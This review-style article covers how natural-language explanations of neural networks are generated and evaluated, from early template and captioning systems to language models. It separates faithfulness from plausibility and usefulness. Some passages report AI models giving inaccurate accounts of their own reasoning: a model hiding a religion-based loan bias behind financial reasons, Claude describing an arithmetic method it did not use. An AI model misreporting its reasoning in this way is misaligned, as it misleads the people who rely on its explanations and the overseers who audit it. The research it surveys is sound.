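# Natural-language explanations of neural networks: how they are generated, and whether they are faithful and useful

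## What it means for text to explain a neural network

A natural-language explanation of a neural network is ordinary prose about why the network produced an output, or about what some part of it computes. Neural networks run chatbots, translation services and image recognition, and they inform some decisions in lending and medicine. A training procedure, rather than a programmer writing rules by hand, adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough. This leaves no readable account of how the network works. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, said in 2025 that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

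For years researchers explained neural networks mainly with heatmaps (colours laid over the input to mark the parts that mattered), importance scores and if-then rules. Explanations in prose have since become common too. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classified about 2,000 papers on the interpretability of language systems and found that nearly half of those from fields outside language processing used natural-language explanations. These explanations are attractive because a judge, a doctor or a loan applicant can read them without training, but an explanation that reads well can still be false.

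### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network works only on numbers. A loan application becomes a list of numbers (income, debt, a code for the district). A text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each token. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. In a simple network, each neuron, or unit of a layer, multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds up the products and an offset, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list x into a new list h = f(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the offsets and f is the function. Training sets W and b.

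The last layer gives the output, such as an approval score from a loan classifier or a probability for every possible next token from a language model. The language model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the computation again. Language models also have components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, but numbers still pass from one layer to the next.

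An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. The experiments in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) use activations from a single token position at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers. Each activation is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens activations to neural activity and calls what they encode Claude's "thoughts". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats that description as open to debate. It is safer to say that an activation holds information that later layers can use.

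### A prediction, a unit or an activation

A text can explain three different things about the network being explained, called the target model. It can explain one prediction, such as why a classifier refused a loan. It can explain one internal unit, as in "this neuron responds to legal vocabulary". Or it can explain one activation, as in "the line is about to end on a rhyme with *rabbit*". Calderon and Reichart distinguish these explanations by the mechanism they cover. An explanation of the whole system covers an input-output mechanism, an explanation of a component covers an internal-internal one, and an explanation of how the network represents its input covers an input-internal one. Most people outside research labs want input-output explanations, while developers who hope to repair or edit a model often need to know what its neurons do.

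The evidence needed to support an explanation depends on what it explains. A text about a prediction makes a causal claim, which can be tested by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the prediction changes. A description of a neuron is a generalisation, so it has to hold across many inputs. A text about an activation describes a single moment of computation, usually by stating what information the vector contains.

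A neural network can encode information that it does not use. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a translation network that encodes the grammatical tree of the source sentence but does not necessarily use it to translate. Experiments on language models have found that they encode tense and number even when neither is relevant to the task. So when a verbalizer (a language model that takes a target model's activation and writes text about it) describes an activation correctly, the description can still be a wrong explanation of the output that followed.

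### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the model's output or state. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the computer reached it. They also argued that readers' ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation.

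Lyu and colleagues describe two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. At the other extreme, one could ask readers which features they would use to make the decision and present their answer as the explanation of the model. They would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. An implausible explanation is hard to interpret, because either the explanation is false or the model works in a strange way.

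An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves someone's performance at a stated task, such as predicting or auditing the model. A useful explanation need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text played no part in the model's reasoning.

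Simulatability, a standard measure of one kind of usefulness, is how much more accurately an observer predicts a model's outputs with explanations than without them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output on an edited version of the input. The experiment balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so that people couldn't score well just by knowing the correct answer. Across five methods, none of which produced free prose, clear gains were rare, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

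Researchers now often use a language model as the observer to save money, but the model may already know enough to predict the classifier's answers without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, the models' predictions still matched the classifier's answers more than 70 percent of the time, whereas always giving the correct answer would have matched them 50 percent of the time. Adding explanations changed the models' predictions little.

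### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's classifier rejects everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else, because it learned from records in which borrowers there often defaulted. A text generator that explains the classifier's decisions writes to one rejected applicant, who earns little: "We declined your application because your income is too low."

The sentence is plausible, because low income is a good reason to refuse a loan and the applicant does have a low income. It is also unfaithful. The classifier would still refuse the application if the income were doubled, but would approve it if only the postcode were changed. An applicant who believes the letter may work for a year to earn more, then apply again and be refused.

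The sentence could nevertheless do well on a simulatability test. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants live in the district, and 45 of them have low incomes, compared with 5 of the 50 applicants from elsewhere. An observer who knows only that the bank refuses half of all applicants will predict about 50 decisions correctly. An observer who believes the rule is "income too low" will predict 90 correctly, those for the 45 poor applicants inside the district and the 45 better-off ones outside it. The false explanation therefore improves accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Counterfactual simulation would reveal the error. If the 45 poor applicants in the district had higher incomes but the same postcodes, the observer would predict 45 approvals, but the bank would still refuse them all.

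In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that this can happen even when an explanation matches all of a model's decisions, because correlated features can substitute for one another. They then built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and wrote a set of rules that imitated it without using either. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw those rules instead of the classifier itself.

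Suppose the bank now sends a faithful letter: "We declined your application because of your postcode." This is close to useless to an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan, since few people will move house to get one. A bank inspector would find the same sentence very useful, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. It might also help an applicant who wanted to lodge a complaint. The letter is equally faithful for every reader, but its usefulness depends on who is reading it and for what purpose.

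Language models have produced real cases much like this one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs of versions that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. Where the religion changed the decision, the model cited it in its written reasoning only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said good credit outweighed the ratio when it approved the loan. The effect is small, and the edits, which a language model wrote, may have changed more than the religion. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

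### Why fluency proves nothing

MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could explain its advice by displaying the rules it had applied. These explanations were faithful because the program used those rules to reach its advice. A language model has no comparable list of rules to display. It learns to write by predicting the next token of human-written text, which contains many reasons, so it learns what a reason for refusing a loan usually looks like. This training does not check whether a stated reason matches the computation behind a particular refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that training generators on human-written explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

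Language models pick up people's habits of explaining along with their language. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) examined 200 answers by GPT-4, then a leading language model, and found explanations in 137, of which 86 contained illustrations such as examples. A teacher who explains 12 ÷ 4 by sharing out a pizza doesn't mean that they thought about pizza to get the answer. When a language model gives the same explanation, readers can easily mistake it for a record of how the model computed the answer.

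Researchers have also compared a model's explanation of its arithmetic with the mechanism it used. Anthropic traced how Claude adds numbers and found parallel paths, some of them approximate. But when asked how it did the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* concludes that the model has no access to its own algorithms, but one example can't establish that. People make similar errors when explaining themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

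Some self-explanations may still be accurate, because a model might have privileged access, meaning that it can draw on information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled evidence for this. They trained two models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for each attribute of the options, then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with near zero for models without the training. However, the models may have learned facts about their preferences during training and then recalled them, rather than observing their own decisions.

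Evidence on whether models can explain themselves accurately is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) than that of other models. A model can write equally well whether or not its account is true, so the quality of the prose doesn't help settle the question.

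### What sentences add to a heatmap, and what they lose

A heatmap can only colour what is in the input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that sentences can also bring in background knowledge. For example, an application may list only an employer's name, while the real reason for refusal is that the employer is about to close. Sentences can also state that something is missing. If an application is refused because it names no guarantor, a heatmap can't show this because there is no word to colour.

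Relations between parts of an input are also hard to show in a heatmap. "Your debt is too high for your income" is a claim about how two numbers relate. A heatmap would colour both numbers, but it would look the same if each had counted against the applicant separately. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such methods assume the parts of an input contribute independently.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes a trade-off in which more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out. Some omission is desirable because, as Siegel and colleagues observe, an explanation that repeated the entire input would always mention the decisive factor but would be uninformative. But a short sentence also tends to omit quantities, such as whether the postcode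 changed the probability of refusal by 2 or 50 percentage points, and exceptions, such as the few applicants for whom income did matter. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a determined critic to find some input on which any given explanation fails, because every explanation is an approximation. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

When the text describes an activation, researchers can measure part of the information lost. Anthropic trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. According to Šekrst and Geld, four or five short fragments of English were enough to recover about 60 to 80 percent of the variation across activations. They add that this figure only compares the rebuilt activations with the originals, so it does not show that the fragments are true. Some are false. In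 one example from Anthropic, the generated text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that did not contain it. A heatmap can highlight the wrong word, but it cannot make this kind of error because it only colours words already in the passage.

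## Why early explanation methods seldom produced text (2006–2021)

Text is the oldest format for explaining AI systems. In the 1970s, MYCIN let users ask questions in English about its reasoning. Vilone and Longo (2021) write in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* that early research on explanation dealt only with text, but text had become the rarest format by the time of their survey.

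### How rare text was

Vilone and Longo collected more than 200 peer-reviewed articles that proposed new explanation methods. They searched Google Scholar, followed the references in the articles they found, and left out articles that only applied an existing method. Their tables list 196 different methods in five classes.

| Output format | Methods | Share | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 78 | 40% | a heatmap over an image |
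| Rules | 47 | 24% | "if age is between 29 and 37 and country is USA, then salary is above 50K" |
| Mixed | 33 | 17% | a heatmap with a caption |
| Numeric | 28 | 14% | a score for each input |
| Textual | 10 | 5% | a sentence naming the beak and eye colour that identify a bird |

Only five of the ten textual methods explain neural networks, and one of those highlights words from the input instead of writing sentences. At least five of the mixed methods also produce sentences. One explains a self-driving car's manoeuvres with a map of the scene and a sentence such as "The car heads down the street because it is clear". Even with these five added, text appears in less than 8 percent of the methods.

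In *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023) concluded that only a handful of recent works either considered natural-language explanations for end users or could generate them. They searched for papers from 2006 to 2021 using terms for explainable AI together with terms for natural language, such as "verbalization". Seventy papers met their criteria, which required journals to rank in the top half of their field and conferences to have an A or B in three separate rankings. They don't say exactly how many works make up the handful, but their comparison table covers 17 papers, two of which used a dialogue system. Because the search favoured text, these numbers don't show what share of all explanation research involved text.

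Explanations in natural language processing were seldom written as text either. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from seven years of the field's main conferences. Thirty-three presented their explanations as highlights or heatmaps, and at most six used natural language.

### Sentences with gaps

According to Cambria and colleagues, most works that presented explanations in natural language used simple techniques such as template filling, though they give no percentage. A template is a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "We declined your application because of your ___." The program scores each input for importance and puts the name of the highest-scoring input in the gap.

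A template can't add a reason of its own, so its sentence is as faithful as the method that fills in the blank. Vilone and Longo describe a method built for a smart kitchen that predicts its user's mood. It starts at the output neuron, follows the largest weight back through each layer to an input, and writes a sentence naming that input. But a large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. A weight of 5 on an input of 0 adds nothing, while a weight of 1 on an input of 3 adds 3. So the sentence could name an input that had no effect on the prediction.

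Templates are easy to control, but their fixed wording can sound unnatural and does not adapt to the reader. To show what was missing, Cambria and colleagues imagine a conversation about a program that classifies job advertisements. The program ignored the word "senior" because it was "too general". It explains this to a data scientist with a statistic about how often the word occurs, and to its developer by saying that "senior" is on a list of words to skip. Cambria and colleagues knew of no system that could do everything in this conversation.

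### Heatmaps needed no extra training

A common way to make a heatmap is to compute a gradient. For an input x_i and an output o, the importance score is the partial derivative ∂o/∂x_i, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose one more unit of debt lowers an approval score by 0.03, while one more unit of income raises it by 0.01. Debt then gets the stronger colour. The software that trains neural networks already calculates derivatives, because training requires knowing how each weight affects the error. Danilevsky and colleagues point out that a single call to this software produces the scores for any layer. Cambria and colleagues also attribute the popularity of charts to ready-made tools and ease of production, though they present this as opinion.

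Producing free-text explanations usually meant training a second model. The bird explanations in the table came from a system by Hendricks and colleagues, which combined an image network with two further networks that wrote the sentences. They trained it to write text that both fit the image and was specific to the species. The extra training may have kept text rare, but this is an inference, because the surveys describe both kinds of method without comparing the resources they need. Extra training would not explain why templates were also rare, since they need no trained generator.

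Heatmaps are easy to produce partly because they leave some of the interpretation to the reader. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that labels a 20-year-old as a "young adult" and a heatmap that highlights the person's teeth. The heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the white teeth or to the smile. A written explanation would have to specify which, and a gradient score alone doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

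### Few human explanations to learn from

Developers trained text generators on large sets of explanations written by people, as *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes. Wiegreffe and Marasović's review, *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), lists 27 datasets with free-text explanations. The largest, e-SNLI, covered about 569,000 examples. The median size was about 12,000 examples, and nine datasets had fewer than 2,500. All 27 were in English, and none covered lending, so a bank that wanted a generator would have had to collect its own explanations.

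The quality of explanations also varied between datasets. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites a comparison in which people preferred the explanations in one dataset of commonsense questions to those in another.

Wiegreffe and Marasović call free text a popular type of explanation and describe many datasets appearing within a short period. They do not attribute the rarity of text explanations to a shortage of data, so that account is an inference. It fits the earlier years and specialised tasks better than it fits 2021.

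Jacovi and Goldberg objected to training on human-written explanations because the people who wrote them were justifying the correct answer, not the model's decision. Larger datasets would not have resolved this objection. For example, a generator trained on loan officers' reasons for past refusals would learn to mention low income, even if the bank's classifier decided by postcode. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* asks whether text produced this way should count as a real explanation.

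### No correct sentence to compare with

Wiegreffe and Marasović describe two conditions for regarding a highlight as faithful: the highlighted words must be enough to produce the prediction, and the remaining words must not be enough. Researchers could check both automatically by deleting words from the input and running the model again. They couldn't do this with a free-text explanation, because its words might not appear in the input.

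The usual alternative was to compare the generated sentence with one written by a person. But Danilevsky and colleagues warn that there may be several valid explanations. Some of the papers they reviewed used BLEU, a score based on the words and phrases two texts share. Suppose the human-written sentence is "Your debt is too high for your income." The sentence "You earn too little to carry what you owe" means much the same but shares only one word with it. "Your debt is too low for your income" shares seven of its eight words and means the opposite. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, asked whether such metrics are useful for assessing users' trust or their ability to spot a system's mistakes.

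The sources describe these difficulties, but the idea that they discouraged researchers from producing text is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that weak evaluation did not stop researchers from publishing heatmaps. Most of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed used heatmaps, and 32 of the 50 had no standardised evaluation or only an informal one.

### Choosing words interrupts the gradient

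Developers could try to train a generator without human-written explanations by rewarding it for sentences that reflect the target model. For example, they could score each sentence by how well an observer predicts the model's decisions after reading it. But ordinary gradient training can't use this score directly, because it adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the score, and sentences don't change by tiny amounts.

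Suppose the generator gives "income" a probability of 0.60 and "postcode" a probability of 0.40, and picks the more likely word. A small change to one weight might shift these probabilities to 0.599 and 0.401. The generator still writes "income", so the score stays the same and the derivative is zero, even if "postcode" would have scored better. Picking words at random according to their probabilities does not help, because the choice still jumps from one word to another.

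The average score over all possible sentences, J = Σ p(s)R(s), does change smoothly, where p(s) is the probability of sentence s and R(s) is its score. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 sequences of ten words, far too many to score. Reinforcement learning generates a sample of sentences, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It estimates the gradient of J by averaging R(s)∇log p(s) over the sample, and the estimate is noisy because the sample contains only a few of the possible sentences. Anthropic used reinforcement learning in 2026 to train its natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then reconstruct the activation from that text.

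Training on human-written explanations avoids this difficulty, because the generator only has to give a high probability to each word the person wrote, and that probability changes smoothly with the weights. Developers therefore found it easier to train on sentences that did not describe the model than to train towards sentences that might. None of the surveys mentions this obstacle, so its role in keeping text rare is also an inference from how training works.

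### Pictures for engineers

One cause stated in the sources is the intended audience. Cambria and colleagues found that most works did not mention an audience, and that these were almost always written for technical users. Reiter similarly lists debugging by developers among the most common goals of explainable AI. His example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Its creators presented it largely as a tool for developers. An engineer who built a model already knows what its inputs mean and may need only a bar chart.

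Other readers need more than the same information put into words. Reiter once helped colleagues evaluate a leaf classifier's written explanations by showing them to a professor of ecology. The professor struggled with some of them because they used features he did not normally use to classify leaves.

Making text easier to read can also make it less accurate. In another of Reiter's examples, a statistical model estimates that a man has a 6 percent risk of developing lung cancer within six years. The most accurate explanation lists all the inputs: his age, sex, race, schooling, family history and smoking. People will probably find it easier to understand an explanation that he may develop cancer because he has smoked a pack a day for 50 years, even though the disease does not run in his family. But this explanation is less faithful to the calculation, because the model combined all the inputs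 into one number without sorting them into reasons for and against.

Many methods also took images as their input. Of the 28 methods that Vilone and Longo list for explaining neural networks with heatmaps or similar masks, 24 work on images. Heatmaps suit images because they can be overlaid on them. This focus on images may help explain why few methods produced text, though Vilone and Longo do not claim so. The inference is fairly weak, because three of their five textual methods for neural networks also explain image classifiers.

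### What language models changed

Generating long passages was still an open problem in 2021. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) noted that generators tended to drift into seemingly random words in longer texts, such as medical reports, and suggested using transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Language models have since made text easy to produce. A developer can give one a list of importance scores and ask for a paragraph for a loan applicant and another for a bank inspector, without building a new generator or collecting a dataset of explanations for the task. This helps explain why Calderon and Reichart's 2024 survey found so many explanations written in prose.

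A language model in this role still has no correct sentence to copy. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that text generated directly from importance scores can read coherently but lose its connection to them. It can include unsupported claims or present a score as proof of a cause. For example, given a high score for "postcode", a language model might write that borrowers in the applicant's area often default, which the score doesn't show even if it is true.

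The language model in this example receives only the scores, not the activations inside the classifier. A few early systems did use activations. InterpNET, a 2017 method in Vilone and Longo's textual class, generated its sentences from them. Text based on a model's internals is still much harder to produce than text that is merely fluent.

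## Networks trained to write justifications (2016–2020)

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built what they believed was the first deep network to justify image classifications in natural language. They distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how the network reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justifications, which cite visible evidence that fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision, so their system was never meant to report how the classifier worked. Later groups did aim to report this, but they trained their systems on much the same kind of text.

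### Captions that identify a bird

The training data consisted of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Each photograph came with five sentences, written to describe the bird rather than to explain its classification. A captioning network trained on such text might mention a white neck and a black back, which would fit both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues wanted a sentence that mentioned the grebe's red eye, which distinguishes it from the albatross.

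Their system starts with an image classifier that names the right species 84 percent of the time. The classifier's second-to-last layer turns the photograph into 8,192 numbers. Two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and retain information about earlier words, then write the sentence. The first receives the previous word. The second receives the first network's output, along with the 8,192 numbers and a vector that represents the predicted species, and computes a probability for every possible next word. The system draws a word from these probabilities and repeats until it draws an end marker.

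Training minimises a loss with two terms. The relevance loss is

L_R = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_0 … w_t, I, C),

where I is the photograph, C is the species, w_0 … w_t are the words so far and N is the number of examples in the batch. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) This loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each word that a person wrote.

The discriminative term rewards sentences that identify the species. A separate classifier takes only the generated sentence s as input, and the reward R_D(s) = p(C | s) is the probability it assigns to the correct species. The full objective is L_R − λE[R_D(s)], where E is the average over sentences the generator might produce and λ sets the weight of the reward. Hendricks and colleagues trained on this term with reinforcement learning, which weights each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward. If the classifier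 assigns the correct species a probability of 0.02 for "a white bird with grey wings" and 0.40 for a sentence about a red eye, the second sentence gets 20 times as much weight in the update.

Neither term depends on why the image classifier chose the species. A sentence about a red eye would receive the same reward even if the classifier had recognised cowbirds by the fields behind them.

To see what each part of the model contributed, Hendricks and colleagues trained versions with some parts removed. They used CIDEr, which gives more weight to rare phrases, to measure how much the generated sentences overlapped with human descriptions of the same photograph. For each generated sentence, they also ranked all 200 species by how closely human descriptions of the species matched it. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 photographs.

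| Version | CIDEr (higher is better) | Rank of the correct species out of 200 | Bird watchers' mean rank out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph only | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photograph and species, no reward | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward, no species | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Full system | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure, but the bird watchers preferred it only slightly, as its mean rank was close to the 3 that random ranking would give. Their second choice was the version that received no photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species.

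Hendricks and colleagues also gave the generator wrong species names. When they labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a very colourful species, the generated sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. The label alone can therefore add a feature to the justification.

### Tying the text to a car's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to generate introspective explanations. The model they wanted to explain was a controller that predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. It divides the image into 240 regions, computes a feature vector x_i for each region and gives each an attention weight α_i, with the weights summing to 1. The rest of the controller receives only the weighted sum y = Σ α_i x_i, so a region with a weight of zero cannot affect the driving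 through this sum.

Kim and colleagues compared three text generators, all of which received the controller's outputs. The strongly aligned generator works directly from the controller's weighted sums. The weakly aligned generator computes its own weights, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's. The penalty is proportional to Σ α_i^c log(α_i^c / α_i^j), where c marks the controller's weights and j the generator's. If the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on a traffic light and 0.2 on a parked car, this sum is 0 when the generator does the same and 0.83 when it reverses the two weights. The third generator computes its own weights without a penalty, and Kim and colleagues called its output "rationalizations".

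In one clip the controller's attention fell on the vehicle ahead. The aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one wrote that the car was turning right. Over 250 clips, however, alignment made little difference to human ratings. A majority of three judges accepted 66.0 percent of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0 percent of the unaligned ones and 62.4 percent of the strongly aligned ones, a gap of nine clips between best and worst. The strongly aligned generator, which had the closest connection to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could have been, such as a possible stop sign, and that this causes errors in the generator's explanations.

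These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The training text had a similar limitation. Annotators watched 77 hours of human driving, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote what the driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are observers' rationalisations, and that a region with a high weight may have no causal effect on the controller. Alignment also does not determine what the sentence should say about a region, such as whether to name a red light or a braking car when the region contains both.

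### A dataset of human reasons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human-written explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The correct label is entailment, and an annotator explained why: "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." With the same premise, the hypothesis "The man owns the truck" would be neutral, since the premise leaves this open, and "The man is asleep in bed" would be a contradiction.

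Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowdworkers explain the labels on about 570,000 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. The workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The researchers asked for explanations that would make sense on their own, and had workers rewrite the 11 percent that merely fitted the two sentences into a stock phrase. They graded 9.6 percent of a sample of 1,000 explanations as wrong or incomplete.

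The dataset was meant partly to discourage shortcuts. Words such as "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and a network given only the hypothesis can get 67 percent of labels right. Camburu and colleagues trained such a network to write explanations and found that only about 7 of 100 were correct. They concluded that shortcuts help much less in writing a correct explanation than in choosing a correct label. A network could still use a shortcut to choose the label, however, and use both sentences to write the explanation.

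### Label first or explanation first

Camburu and colleagues compared two designs. In one, predict-then-explain, a network encodes the premise as a vector u and the hypothesis as a vector v, and combines them into f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v], where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A classifier computes the label from f, and a text generator then writes the explanation from f and the label. The training loss is αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation, and α = 0.6 gave the most accurate labels.

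In explain-then-predict, a generator writes an explanation from the two sentences, without a label. A second network, trained separately, takes only the explanation as input and predicts the label. This is possible because e-SNLI explanations usually reveal the label. The second network reached 96.83 percent accuracy on those explanations.

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only those where the network had chosen the right label.

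| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none written |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Networks that wrote the explanation before predicting the label were about two points less accurate on labels but produced better explanations. The order may not have caused these differences, because Camburu and colleagues selected the predict-then-explain network based on its labels and the others based on their text. They also added attention, which lets the generator focus on particular words in the input, only to an explain-then-predict network.

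Their results also show that automatic scores were a poor measure of explanation quality. The predict-then-explain network's explanations were wrong about two-thirds of the time, yet they scored 22.40 on BLEU, which measures word and phrase overlap, almost the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against one another.

Better language models soon improved the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, rebuilt explain-then-predict with pretrained models and raised label accuracy to 86.22 percent. On average, their annotators accepted about 92 percent of the explanations that accompanied correct labels. The acceptance rate fell to 47 percent on more varied sentences from another dataset, where the developers of the original predict-then-explain network had graded only 2 percent of its explanations as correct.

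All these figures measure whether an explanation is a good argument for the label. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, calls this correctness and distinguishes it from faithfulness. The 2018 paper made a less careful claim, that the explain-then-predict results gave more reason to trust that the network chose correct labels "for the right reasons".

### Making a network contradict itself

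In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictory explanations from the explain-then-predict network with attention. For example, a network might explain one answer with "there is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same image with "there is no dog in the image". Such contradictions are a warning sign that can be found without access to the network's internals.

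One case started from a premise about a man snowboarding in midair and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow". The network answered entailment and explained: "Snowboarding is done outside." The search then went through these steps:

1. Simple rules turn the explanation into contradictory statements, such as "Snowboarding is not done outside". The rules delete "not" or move the content into a phrase typical of another label.
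2. A second network, trained to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis, proposes a hypothesis that might produce the contradictory statement. Here it proposed "The guy is outside".
3. The original network receives the same premise with the new hypothesis. In this case it answered contradiction.
4. The program checks whether the new explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements. It did.

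Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. They therefore estimated about 443 genuine cases, a success rate of 4.51 percent. The true rate could well be higher, because the search missed contradictions worded differently from those it looked for. Yet ordinary use might seldom reveal a contradiction, because three attempts to find them by hand all failed.

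A contradiction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The network might detect the dog when it processes one question and miss it when it processes another, in which case both explanations would be faithful and the decision process would be faulty. This could be true of the snowboarding case, because that network chooses its label from the explanation, so a false explanation can directly cause a wrong answer. Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a bank that decides by postcode could always blame low income and never contradict itself.

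Newer networks also gave contradictory explanations. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, tested one based on T5, a pretrained language model. The old search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19 percent of test pairs. Their own search, which also swapped in antonyms and unrelated nouns, took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88 percent. Adding relevant facts to the input reduced this rate only to 11.45 percent. On a set of commonsense questions, this network's explanations got better ratings than an older network's but contradicted each other more often.

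### Learning what people would say

A generator trained on human-written reasons learns what people would say about a bird, a driver or a pair of sentences, rather than why the target model made its decision. Better writing does not fix this basic flaw. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) quotes a warning from the developers of the T5-based network that their model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

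Giving a generator access to the target model's internals doesn't by itself make its explanations faithful. The bird generator received the classifier's 8,192 numbers, and the predict-then-explain generator received the same vector f as the label classifier. But f holds much more information than the classifier uses. The classifier could rely on the trace of the word "sleeping" in f, while the generator uses the rest of f to write a sensible argument.

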